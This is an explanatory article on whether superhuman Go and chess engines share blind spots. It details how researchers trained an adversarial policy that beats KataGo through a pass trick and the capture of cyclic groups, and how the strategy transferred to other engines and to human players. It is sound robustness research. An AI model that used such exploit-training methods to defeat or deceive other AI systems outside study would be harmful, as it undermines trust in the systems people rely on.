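# Do superhuman game engines share blind spots with each other and with people?

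## How game engines judge a position, and what a shared blind spot is

A game engine is a program that plays a board game, such as chess or Go, and evaluates its positions. Engines have been stronger than people for some time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Players now learn by running their own games through an engine, and they mostly trust its evaluation of each move.

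Even the strongest engines sometimes badly misjudge a position, including some that a beginner would get right. Checking with a second engine, which other people built and trained, helps only if that engine misjudges different positions.

### Search and evaluation

*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) uses a sacrifice that most club players know to explain how an engine uses evaluation and search. Evaluation judges the position as it stands. In this example, the two sides have equal material and White has slightly more space, which suggests a small edge for White. Search works through the moves and replies that could follow. It shows that White can give up a bishop for the pawn on h7, beside the black king, and then either give checkmate or win material.

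An engine needs both search and evaluation because it can almost never search to the end of the game. It stops earlier, evaluates the positions it has reached, and works backwards to find the move that leads to the best of them. It can therefore misjudge a position either because it wrongly evaluated the positions where it stopped or because it never looked at the move that mattered.

### Engines that learn from self-play

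Most of the engines in this field copy AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and no other knowledge of the games. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts during training. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that estimates the result. Programmers call the part that suggests moves the policy network and the part that estimates the result the value network. In AlphaZero and its successors, these are two outputs of one network, so both can be wrong if the shared layers represent a pattern incorrectly.

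Training starts from random settings. The program plays games against itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the value network's estimate, so the first term penalises bad predictions of who will win. The second term pulls the policy network's probability p(a) for each move a towards π(a), the share of the program's look-ahead search spent on that move. The last term keeps the settings θ from growing too large. The network learns to guess immediately what it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

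All the training positions come from the program's own games. The first main run of Wu's Go engine, KataGo, produced 4.2 million games (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). But the network hardly trains on kinds of positions that neither side ever steers towards. Wu, like DeepMind, mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program occasionally tries a move its policy network rates as poor.

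The look-ahead itself is a Monte Carlo tree search. In spite of the name it involves no dice here. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the loop: start at the current position, follow promising moves down the tree until reaching a position the search has not yet examined, have the network evaluate it, and carry the result back up the path. Each trip is one visit. At every fork the search takes the move with the highest value of

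Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

where Q is the average evaluation of everything found beyond that move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of visits it has had, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits.

For example, suppose there are only two moves. The policy network gives the first 99% and the second 1%, and the first keeps an average evaluation of 0.2. With Wu's constant of 1.1, and with untried moves counting as draws (AlphaZero's convention), the search makes about 500 visits before it tries the second move. If the value network then wrongly scores the resulting position at −0.3, the search does not try that move again until it has made more than 8,000 visits in total. Even if the second move wins by force a few turns later, the search would take a very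 long time to find the win. More visits do correct errors, but slowly when the policy and value networks are wrong about the same move.

AlphaZero trained with 800 visits per move. With one visit, the engine doesn't look ahead and plays directly from its policy network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

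DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so other people rebuilt it. Leela Zero, a volunteer project, reimplemented AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that immediately preceded AlphaZero. Facebook built its own reimplementation for Go, ELF OpenGo, and released the code and models (Ma, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2019). KataGo, released in 2019, became stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. Its early training ran on private hardware until June 2020, and volunteers later continued from where the last run ended. By September 2026 the KataGo project had moved on to transformers, the network design behind today's language models. The main chess version is Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which *Road to Perfection* (2021) describes as an adaptation of Leela Zero.

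These programs form one engine family because they share a design and a way of training, but each project trained its own network on its own self-play games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. If two of the Go engines have the same weakness, neither network got it from the other, so it must come from what they have in common: the architecture, the self-play, the search, and Go itself.

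### How Stockfish differs

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, uses an older method called alpha-beta search, which saves work by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move. For example, if Stockfish has found a move that keeps the game level, and the first reply it checks to another move wins a rook for the opponent, it can skip the remaining replies because the second move is already known to be worse.

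This kind of cut is always safe. Stockfish also makes cuts that are closer to guesses, and *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes several. The engine sorts moves by how good they look and searches the later ones less deeply. It also abandons some lines early because their evaluation is already very poor. A sacrifice that gains an advantage ten moves later looks poor at first, so Stockfish can miss it for a while. With enough time the engine goes back and searches these lines properly, and with unlimited time it would find the best move.

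Stockfish long evaluated positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand, which gave points for material, king safety, pawn structure and other features. In 2020 the project added a small neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network is fast because a chess move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program recalculates only the parts that those inputs affect. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten formula entirely.

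Roughly speaking, the AlphaZero family examines few positions with a large, slow network, while Stockfish examines many more with a small, fast one. When Silver and colleagues compared the two designs in 2017, AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Stockfish 18 can exceed 500 million on the best current hardware.

Stockfish and Leela make somewhat different mistakes, as their different designs would suggest. According to the Lc0 project's wiki, Leela misses fairly shallow tactics for an engine of its strength, which a broad search tends to find. But the two engines are less independent than their designs suggest. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, has a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish therefore learned to evaluate positions partly from Leela's scores and could have picked up some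 of Leela's misjudgements. Its much deeper search may well correct many of them. Still, agreement between the two engines is not fully independent confirmation that an evaluation is right.

### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. The stones do not move afterwards. A group is a single stone or several stones of one colour connected along the lines, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes all its stones from the board.

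A group that surrounds two separate holes, called eyes, is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but the stone that filled the first eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, and most rule sets forbid such a move. A group is alive if its owner can always save it and dead if its owner cannot, though dead stones may stay on the board until the end of the game.

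At the end of a game of Go, each player scores a point for every place on the board that their stones occupy or surround. White, who moves second, gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points. A close game is decided by a point or two, while losing a group of 40 stones shifts the balance by about 80 points. Human players learn early to check whether their big groups are alive. KataGo's best-known weakness is that it misjudges whether a group is alive when the group is cyclic, meaning that its stones form a closed loop around other stones.

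### What "superhuman" rests on

An engine is superhuman if it is stronger than the best human players in ordinary games. The evidence comes from game results, and relatively few of those games are against people. ELF OpenGo was called superhuman after winning all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Wang and colleagues note that a 20–0 score only supports a win rate of at least 83% against players of that strength, at the 95% confidence level.

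Their argument for KataGo is less direct. They started from ELF OpenGo's record, linked KataGo to it through matches between programs, and converted the result to Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Without any search, KataGo's strongest network at the time was rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. At 512 visits per move, it was rated about 4,500, while the top human player was at 3,845. With that lead, KataGo would be expected to win more than 40 games for every loss.

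There is little reason to doubt the conclusion, but the calculation assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a still larger margin. That is roughly true among players who are all trying to play good Go, but not for an adversarial policy, a player trained to beat one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues' adversary, for example, beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

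Superhuman engines are not perfect. Haque, Husna and colleagues argue this in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* without analysing any position. Under perfect play from a fixed start, either the same colour wins every game or every game is a draw. When the strongest engines play themselves, Black wins some games and White wins others, so they must be making mistakes.

Those mistakes could all be tiny, but a highly rated engine can also make gross ones, because its rating is an average over the positions that actually come up. If a type of position arises in one game out of 10,000 and the engine loses every time, its win rate would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to detect in a match of realistic length.

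Self-play gives some protection, because a program that keeps playing against itself tends to expose its more obvious weaknesses and train them away, as Wang and colleagues say. It fails when a weakness is hard to find by chance, or when both sides misjudge a position in the same way and neither tries to exploit the error.

### Blind spots

A blind spot is a class of positions that an engine misjudges consistently and by a wide margin. A single odd position does not count, and neither does an estimate of 60% where 50% would be right. Whether an engine has a blind spot also depends on how much it searches. If its raw network misjudges some positions but a search of a hundred visits corrects the errors, the network has a blind spot but the engine, as people normally run it, does not.

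"Misjudge" could refer to a wrong evaluation, a wrong move or a lost game, which are different things. Chess and Go involve no luck and no hidden information, so every position has a true result, the one that perfect play by both sides would produce. An evaluation is wrong if it differs from that result, for example by giving a 95% chance of winning in a lost position. A move is wrong if it makes the true result worse, for example by turning a win into a draw. Haque and colleagues count mistakes this way, and they exclude positions that are already lost, where no move can make the result worse. A mistake leads to a loss only if the opponent can punish it.

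An engine can misjudge a position and still play adequate moves. In chess, for example, it may report a winning advantage in a fortress, a position where the weaker side holds a draw because the other side cannot break in. An engine may also blunder without affecting the score, if its opponent has the same blind spot and doesn't punish the mistake.

Sometimes all of this goes wrong at once. Klein's example is a 2008 online game between the engine Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The position was blocked, and Rybka was ahead on material. It could have drawn by repeating moves, but because of its extra material it made a bad move to avoid the draw and eventually lost.

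Experiments on blind spots measure different things. Tests against an adversary count lost games, comparisons with perfect play count wrong moves, and comparisons between two engines often measure only differences in evaluation, so a 5% rate in one kind of experiment is not equivalent to a 5% rate in another.

How often a blind spot does harm also depends on how positions arise. In ordinary play they arise mostly by chance, and the engine in the example above meets its bad positions once in 10,000 games. An opponent who knows how to set up such a position can produce it in nearly every game, and the same engine then loses almost every time. A low error rate in ordinary games is therefore very weak evidence of how an engine will perform against someone who deliberately seeks out its blind spots.

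### Correlated failure

Two engines have correlated failures if they fail on the same positions more often than they would by chance. The rate expected by chance is the product of their separate failure rates.

Take two engines, A and B, that each err on 2% of the positions in some collection. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the positions, or 0.04%. Suppose a count shows that both in fact err on 1%. That is 25 times as many. In a collection of 10,000 positions the numbers look like this:

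| | If errors were independent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both engines err | 4 | 100 |
| Only A errs | 196 | 100 |
| Only B errs | 196 | 100 |
| Neither errs | 9,604 | 9,700 |

The correlation coefficient puts the same information on a scale where 0 means the engines' errors are independent and 1 means they err on exactly the same positions. It is the difference between the joint failure rate and the product of the single rates, P(A) and P(B), divided by the square root of P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)). Here that gives (0.01 − 0.0004) / (0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.49.

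The top two rows show what this means for someone using B to check A. A makes 200 errors. An independent checker would judge 196 of those positions correctly and miss 4. The correlated checker misses 100, or half, although it is still right on 98% of positions overall.

The engines' agreement rate would not reveal the problem, because they are both right or both wrong on 98% of the positions in the example, compared with about 96% if their errors were independent. A modest sample would not reveal it either. In 100 positions, one would expect one joint error in the example and 0.04 under independence, and a single joint error is weak evidence. The difference becomes hard to miss only with a thousand positions or more.

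The multiple of 25 has to be read alongside the engines' individual error rates, because they limit how high it can go. If each engine has an error rate of 2%, the joint rate cannot exceed 2%, so the multiple cannot exceed 50. If each has an error rate of 20%, the multiple cannot exceed 5, even for two identical engines. Multiples from different studies are therefore directly comparable only if the individual error rates are similar.

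A correlation does not by itself show that the engines share a design flaw, since some positions are harder than others even for unrelated engines. It also depends on which positions are tested. Suppose a researcher tests B only on positions that A gets wrong. If B fails on most of them, that is a real and possibly alarming finding. But A's failure rate in this collection is 100% by construction, so the joint failure rate equals the product of the single rates whatever B does, and the correlation formula divides zero by zero. To calculate a correlation, the researcher would also have to include positions that A gets right.

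## The adversary that beats KataGo

To test whether two engines fail on the same positions, a researcher first needs positions on which one of them fails, and ordinary games contain very few. Wang and colleagues looked for them by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. They picked KataGo because it was the strongest Go engine the public could download, and because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

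Researchers can also build a position by hand that KataGo plays badly. In one such position, Black wins with a plan that a beginner could follow: whenever White plays into the gap between two black groups, Black connects them, and the connected stones eventually capture a large white group. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. But the position looks nothing like a real game and might never arise when KataGo is playing. An adversary that plays only legal moves from an empty board avoids this problem, because KataGo's own moves help produce every position in which it loses.

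### Training against a frozen opponent

The attacker can feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but cannot see the numerical weights inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access. KataGo does not change during the experiment, so it cannot learn from its losses.

An attacker with enough computing power could beat KataGo by training a stronger Go engine, which would reveal nothing about blind spots. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used and tested how well it played Go in general. It plays poorly enough that even amateurs beat it.

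The adversary is trained much as KataGo was, except that it plays every game against the frozen KataGo. It learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its network starts from random settings and is small enough that evaluating a position takes about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's network needs.

The look-ahead search needed a bigger change. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search chooses the opponent's moves in the same way as the engine's own, which is accurate in self-play but not against KataGo. The modified search still uses the usual formula for the adversary's moves, but when it is KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's policy network and samples a move from the network's probabilities.

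Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins (+1) if KataGo replies wrongly and loses (−1) if it replies correctly. An ordinary search would soon find the correct reply and rate the trap close to −1. But if KataGo's policy network gives the wrong reply a probability of 90%, nine out of ten simulations in the modified search follow that reply. The trap's average value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the adversary plays it.

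This version of the search assumes that KataGo plays directly from its policy network, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns. It predicts the replies much better, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could take about 2.5 million network evaluations. They mostly used the first version, which needs far less computation.

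A network with random settings would lose almost every game against the full KataGo and have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues solved this with a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. The KataGo project publishes networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on to a later one when it was winning more than half of its games. Once their main adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps from one visit per move to 131,072.

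### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against a version of KataGo that didn't use search, and it found an odd way to win. It takes one corner of the board, lets KataGo have the rest, and scatters some weak stones across KataGo's area. Eventually KataGo passes, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game.

The experiment used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are popular in computer Go because a program can apply them without judging which stones are dead. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The adversary's corner therefore counts, but most of KataGo's much larger area counts for nobody because it still contains the adversary's stray stones.

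The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo typically predicted a win by about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

Go players were unimpressed, because people playing each other agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them, and by that convention KataGo had won these games easily. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one player objected that the researchers hadn't really beaten KataGo: "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". The trick wasn't entirely new either. A former moderator in the same thread recalled a cheat who, a couple of years earlier, had found a way to provoke a bot into passing early and had used it from several accounts.

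Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. KataGo trains on several rule sets, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. Wang and colleagues used the rule set most common in that training and switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass more readily against people.

KataGo would have lost the disputed games under its training rules as well. Those rules excuse a player from capturing stray stones inside unconditionally safe territory, but KataGo's territory in those games was not unconditionally safe. When the argument continued on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one Go player cited this exemption to claim that the experiment had used different rules from KataGo's training. He withdrew the claim after looking up the definition of unconditionally safe territory.

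KataGo's behavior when it searches is better evidence than either side's reading of the rules. If KataGo were just playing by different rules, it would keep passing however long it searched. Instead, a little search finds that the adversary could also pass and win, and KataGo plays on. So the network evaluated these positions wrongly. But hardly anyone runs KataGo with too little search to avoid this mistake, so the blind spot belonged to the network, not to the engine as people normally use it.

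Early reports disagreed about how much search KataGo needs to resist the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop version of the work by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, gave a win rate above 80% against a KataGo with nearly superhuman search. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's creator could not reproduce this and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the passing. Wang and colleagues later repeated the evaluation with settings closer to those of normal matches. Even with the compute-heavy search that predicts KataGo's replies, the adversary's win rate fell from 88% when KataGo used 8 visits to 8% at 16, and from 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo.

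They then patched KataGo by hand so that it cannot pass while it has a legal move outside its own unconditionally safe territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. The patch barely weakens KataGo in ordinary play, since the patched version won 46% of its games against the unpatched one. But it creates a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, which the patched program cannot do. Another adversary learned to exploit this, so Wang and colleagues also tested their next attack on the unpatched KataGo.

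### The cyclic attack, move by move

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the patch was meant to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick. A player in the Online Go Server thread had written that he would love to see a "true" attack on KataGo but wasn't sure one was possible, and by the end of November 2022 someone had posted a link to one there.

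The new adversary trained against the patched program and learned to capture a large cyclic group. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes its strategy as simple and easy for people to interpret. The adversary places some bait stones, KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds and captures the ring.

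Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the team's Go expert, analyzed one game in detail on *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo played Black with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played White with 600 visits.

White plays badly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, puts its own chance of winning above 90%. A strong human player in Black's place would also be well ahead. At move 20 White starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board as bait. Any experienced player would call the group dead. Elsewhere White stays low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and Black takes over the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that Black's strength there helps White later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

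At move 74 White begins to use the "dead" stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the black stones around them become an isolated group that forms a closed loop, while White completes a second ring outside it.

To survive, a surrounded group must make two eyes, connect to a safe group, or capture some of the stones surrounding it. Black could save the ring by capturing the bait, so it makes sense to call the bait dead as long as Black can capture it in time. But the bait stays on the board until Black does so, and meanwhile White is filling the ring's liberties from outside. If the ring runs out of liberties first, White captures it and the bait survives.

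At move 189 Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Pelrine says the saving moves are straightforward and someone who had played Go for a few months might find them. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer be saved. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

The scoring objection doesn't apply here, because White captures the stones during play, which is valid under any rules of Go. The margins are also large. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary wins eight games by 47.5 to 133.5 points and loses two by 155.5 and 231.5. A failed attack leaves the adversary with almost nothing, because it has given up most of the board to set up the trap.

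KataGo's evaluations give very little warning of the capture. For most of a typical game, its estimate of its winning chances stays above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when the group could no longer be saved for some time already. In other games the estimate swings back and forth. In one, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, it was 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250, above 99% on move 254, below 1% on move 266, 99% on move 268 and below 1% again on move 272. The adversary captured the group on move 273.

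### How often it wins

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, always with 600 visits, against the unpatched KataGo at four levels of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo is superhuman at little more than 128 visits. The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, so the attack works despite the patch.

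The last two rows are less precise than the others. With only 50 games, a 72% win rate is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also had to split the search of ten million visits across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make an engine somewhat weaker than running the same number of visits one after another. Even so, an opponent that loses to amateurs should not win any games at this level.

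The adversary could probably have done better. It lost 9 of its 50 games at a million visits. In 5 of those it lost from a winning position, mainly because it predicted KataGo's replies without search. The more compute-intensive version of its search found the right move in all five positions, in two of them with only ten simulated visits for KataGo. The win rates in the table are therefore a lower bound on how badly KataGo can do against an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

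Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 data-centre chip. KataGo's strongest network had taken at least 15,881 days, so the adversary used at most 14% as much computation, much of it to run KataGo's search. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

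Wang and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently strange play could confuse KataGo by writing simple programs that play random moves, fill the edge of the board, follow a spiral or mirror KataGo's moves. The edge program won 45% of its games as White against the unpatched KataGo without search. But none of the programs did well once KataGo had four visits, or against the patched version even without search. The adversary had learned something much more specific than strange play. It also wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines, the sizes at which it manages to build the ring.

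The adversary learned this slowly. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of them not cyclic. This almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because the search found the capture in advance. At around 270 million steps the adversary switched mainly to capturing cyclic groups, but it didn't start winning regularly against KataGo with search until near 500 million. By then, more moves separated KataGo's fatal mistake from the capture.

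### Whether more search solves the problem

The win rates fall as KataGo searches more, which suggests that search helps KataGo judge cyclic groups. But the adversary also predicts KataGo's replies less accurately when KataGo searches more, and this might lower the win rates too. Another possibility is that KataGo builds fewer rings without judging them any better, which Wang and colleagues compare to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one.

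The researchers therefore tested KataGo on single positions, without the adversary. From each of ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, their Go expert picked the last position in which it could still have won. They then ran KataGo on these positions with increasing numbers of visits. It preferred a winning move in 2 of the 10 positions with 5,000 visits, in 5 with 50,000, in 7 with 250,000, and in 8 with 500,000. Of the remaining two positions, it chose a losing move in one and a move that didn't decide the game either way in the other.

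So search does improve KataGo's judgement, and 500,000 visits is feasible for someone willing to wait. But these positions were fairly easy. They came from an older adversary that had never trained against more than 256 visits, and the expert had chosen positions with clear right and wrong moves.

The finished adversary sets deeper traps than the older version. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the older version with 25 wins by the finished one against KataGo at ten million visits. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save its stones and their capture, and the average rose from 6.4 to 8.4.

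Each extra move multiplies the number of possible continuations, so two extra moves can make the search much larger. With ten options per move, six moves would give a million continuations and eight would give a hundred million. KataGo's search is far more selective than that, but the networks that guide it misjudge the ring, so it tends to give few visits to the moves that would save the group.

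Finally, Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and again found the last position in each from which it could have won. Given a billion visits, roughly a hundred times what engines use in tournaments against each other, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions.

These five positions are a small sample, and an unfavourable one because KataGo had already failed on them with a million visits. A billion visits may still help in other positions with cyclic groups. But nobody can rely on search alone to remove the weakness with present hardware, and an analyst who leaves KataGo running overnight on such a position may still get the same wrong answer.

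### How often it matters in ordinary games

The experiment cannot settle this question, because the adversary's strategy is to build rings. Even in ten losses that the team examined, it had built a ring or come within one stone of completing one. Large rings are very rare in ordinary games. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. The commenter also said that a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

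If this informed guess is about right, KataGo loses at most one ordinary game in a thousand because of the weakness. The adversary also won a few percent of its games against two other engines without training on them, but we cannot tell from its results against KataGo how far other programs share the weakness.

The rarity also helps explain why the weakness lasted so long. Professionals and many amateurs had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its misjudgement of rings before their adversary did. They learned of the problem only after they had trained the adversary.

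## Whether separately trained Go programs have the same weaknesses

KataGo's misjudgement of rings could be an accident of one training run, so people have tested other Go programs for it. Wang and colleagues ran their trained adversary, unchanged, against two of them, and it won about one game in twenty. Human players who had studied the adversary's games used its strategy to beat at least five different programs.

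### How separate the programs are

The Go programs in the AlphaZero family share a design, but some are more independent of each other than others. Wu started KataGo from random play and used no outside game records. He borrowed some techniques from other programs, but these don't carry over those programs' evaluations of particular positions. Like Leela Zero, KataGo began with a small network and switched to larger ones during training, and one of its search settings came from Sai, another replication of AlphaGo Zero.

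Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are more closely related. Wu notes that Leela Zero also trained on ELF OpenGo's data and that the two programs' networks are compatible. Leela Zero could therefore have picked up some of ELF OpenGo's misjudgements, so a position that both get wrong is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than two independent failures would be. Sai isn't fully separate either, since Leela Zero's author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, co-wrote the paper that introduced Sai.

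Two of the strongest programs, FineArt from the Chinese company Tencent and Golaxy from Beijing Shenke Technology, are closed. Wu knew of no publication describing Golaxy's methods. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) think that both programs probably use the same design principles as the open ones. There is slightly more evidence about FineArt's design, because Tencent also released a program called PhoenixGo, which *Learning to Play* describes as based on the AlphaGo Zero architecture. Outsiders cannot check whether either company trained its program on games from the public programs.

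KataGo is now trained less separately than before. In April 2026 the project began generating self-play games with a large model that an outside team, ZhiziGo, had helped train, and it took in extra training data along with the model. This doesn't affect the experiments below, which used much older networks. But anyone using one current program to check another should first find out whether either trained on the other's games.

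### The trained adversary against other programs

Zero-shot transfer means using an attack on a program it was never trained against. Wang and colleagues tried this on the final networks of Leela Zero, with up to 40,000 visits per move, and ELF OpenGo, with 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, so the team estimates that both are superhuman.

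The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true win rate could be from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo, so the results don't show which program is more vulnerable. Both rates are far below the same adversary's 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary's win rates are still much too high for such a weak player. A public version of it played more than 2,300 games on the KGS Go server and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice, who should practically never beat a superhuman program. Tony Wang, one of the researchers, wrote in the comments under the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that, going by human ratings, someone who beat the world's top player in 3.5% of games would rank among the best 250 players in the world.

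The adversary also won these games by capturing a ring of stones. In its two wins against Leela Zero on the project's *Transfer* page, it finished with every point on the board.

The low win rates do not mean that the attack fails against other engines. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* read them that way and thought the problem was "one particular AI having issues", but withdrew this after Tony Wang explained how the adversary had won and noted that a person had also beaten Leela Zero with the same strategy.

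### People who copied the attack

That person was Pelrine, the team's Go expert. He studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. The table combines his results, from the project's *Human games* page, with the trained adversary's.

| Attacker | Opponent | Opponent's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 8 of 132 |
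| Trained adversary | ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 5 of 142 |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005 (a KataGo bot) | not stated | 14 of 15 |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero | 4,096 | 6 of 9 |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero | 100,000 | one published win |
| Pelrine | KataGo | 100,000 | one published win |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot on KGS at the time, and its operator had no connection with the research team. In the one game Pelrine lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough territory elsewhere to win.

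He also beat this bot after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

The comparison on Leela Zero is the most useful because both attackers played the same program. Pelrine won six of his nine games, and the adversary won 6% of its games. Nine games is a small sample, and Leela Zero searched less against Pelrine than against the adversary, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

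The published game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits shows how he did this. He had placed the bait by move 61. At move 95 he could have made a safe connection, but he took a risk and tried to surround the ring instead. He had surrounded it by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved its stones by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't do so in time and resigned at move 199.

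Wang and colleagues report that other players have since repeated the attack on ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The paper gives no win rates for these games, so we know that the attack can work on these programs but not how reliably. Tencent keeps FineArt closed, but the players needed no access to its network because they had learned the strategy from attacks on a public program.

There is less evidence on Golaxy. In the LessWrong discussion, Tony Wang cited a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, Golaxy and FineArt all misjudge the same kind of ring positions. He added that an error in a test position doesn't prove that anyone could steer a game into such a position. Tseng and colleagues later listed Golaxy among the programs on which the attack works.

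KataGo's creator tested for shared weaknesses more directly, as he describes in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent replication of AlphaZero, and checked their networks' predictions. All three badly misjudged rings, as KataGo did.

This is some of the best evidence that the programs share the blind spot, because it doesn't depend on whether an attacker can get a ring onto the board. The check was informal, though, and he doesn't say how many positions he tried. Because he chose a type of position that KataGo gets wrong, nobody can calculate a correlation from his results.

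### Why the trained adversary did worse than a person

This strategy works only if the attacker gets the other program to build a ring and the program then misjudges it. A program with a different style may never build the ring, even if it would misjudge one as badly as KataGo does.

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, so it was poorly prepared for a new style. When it played Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

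A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the plan includes ten moves where the opponent must reply as the adversary predicts. If KataGo does so 99.7% of the time, the plan works in 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, of games. If another program does so 75% of the time, the plan works in 0.75¹⁰, or just under 6%. Those are roughly the win rates the team measured against KataGo and Leela Zero, even though the example assumes that both programs are equally vulnerable once the ring exists. A person who gets an unexpected reply can look for another way to surround the group.

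KataGo's creator thinks the adversary doesn't consistently beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo mainly because it trained against KataGo instead, and partly because the programs play in different styles. He expects that an adversary trained against either of them would beat it consistently, but the team behind the adversary hasn't tested this. The team also didn't give the adversary an accurate model of its new opponents, because that would have taken a lot of programming and Tony Wang wasn't sure it would have helped.

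### Transfer between versions of KataGo

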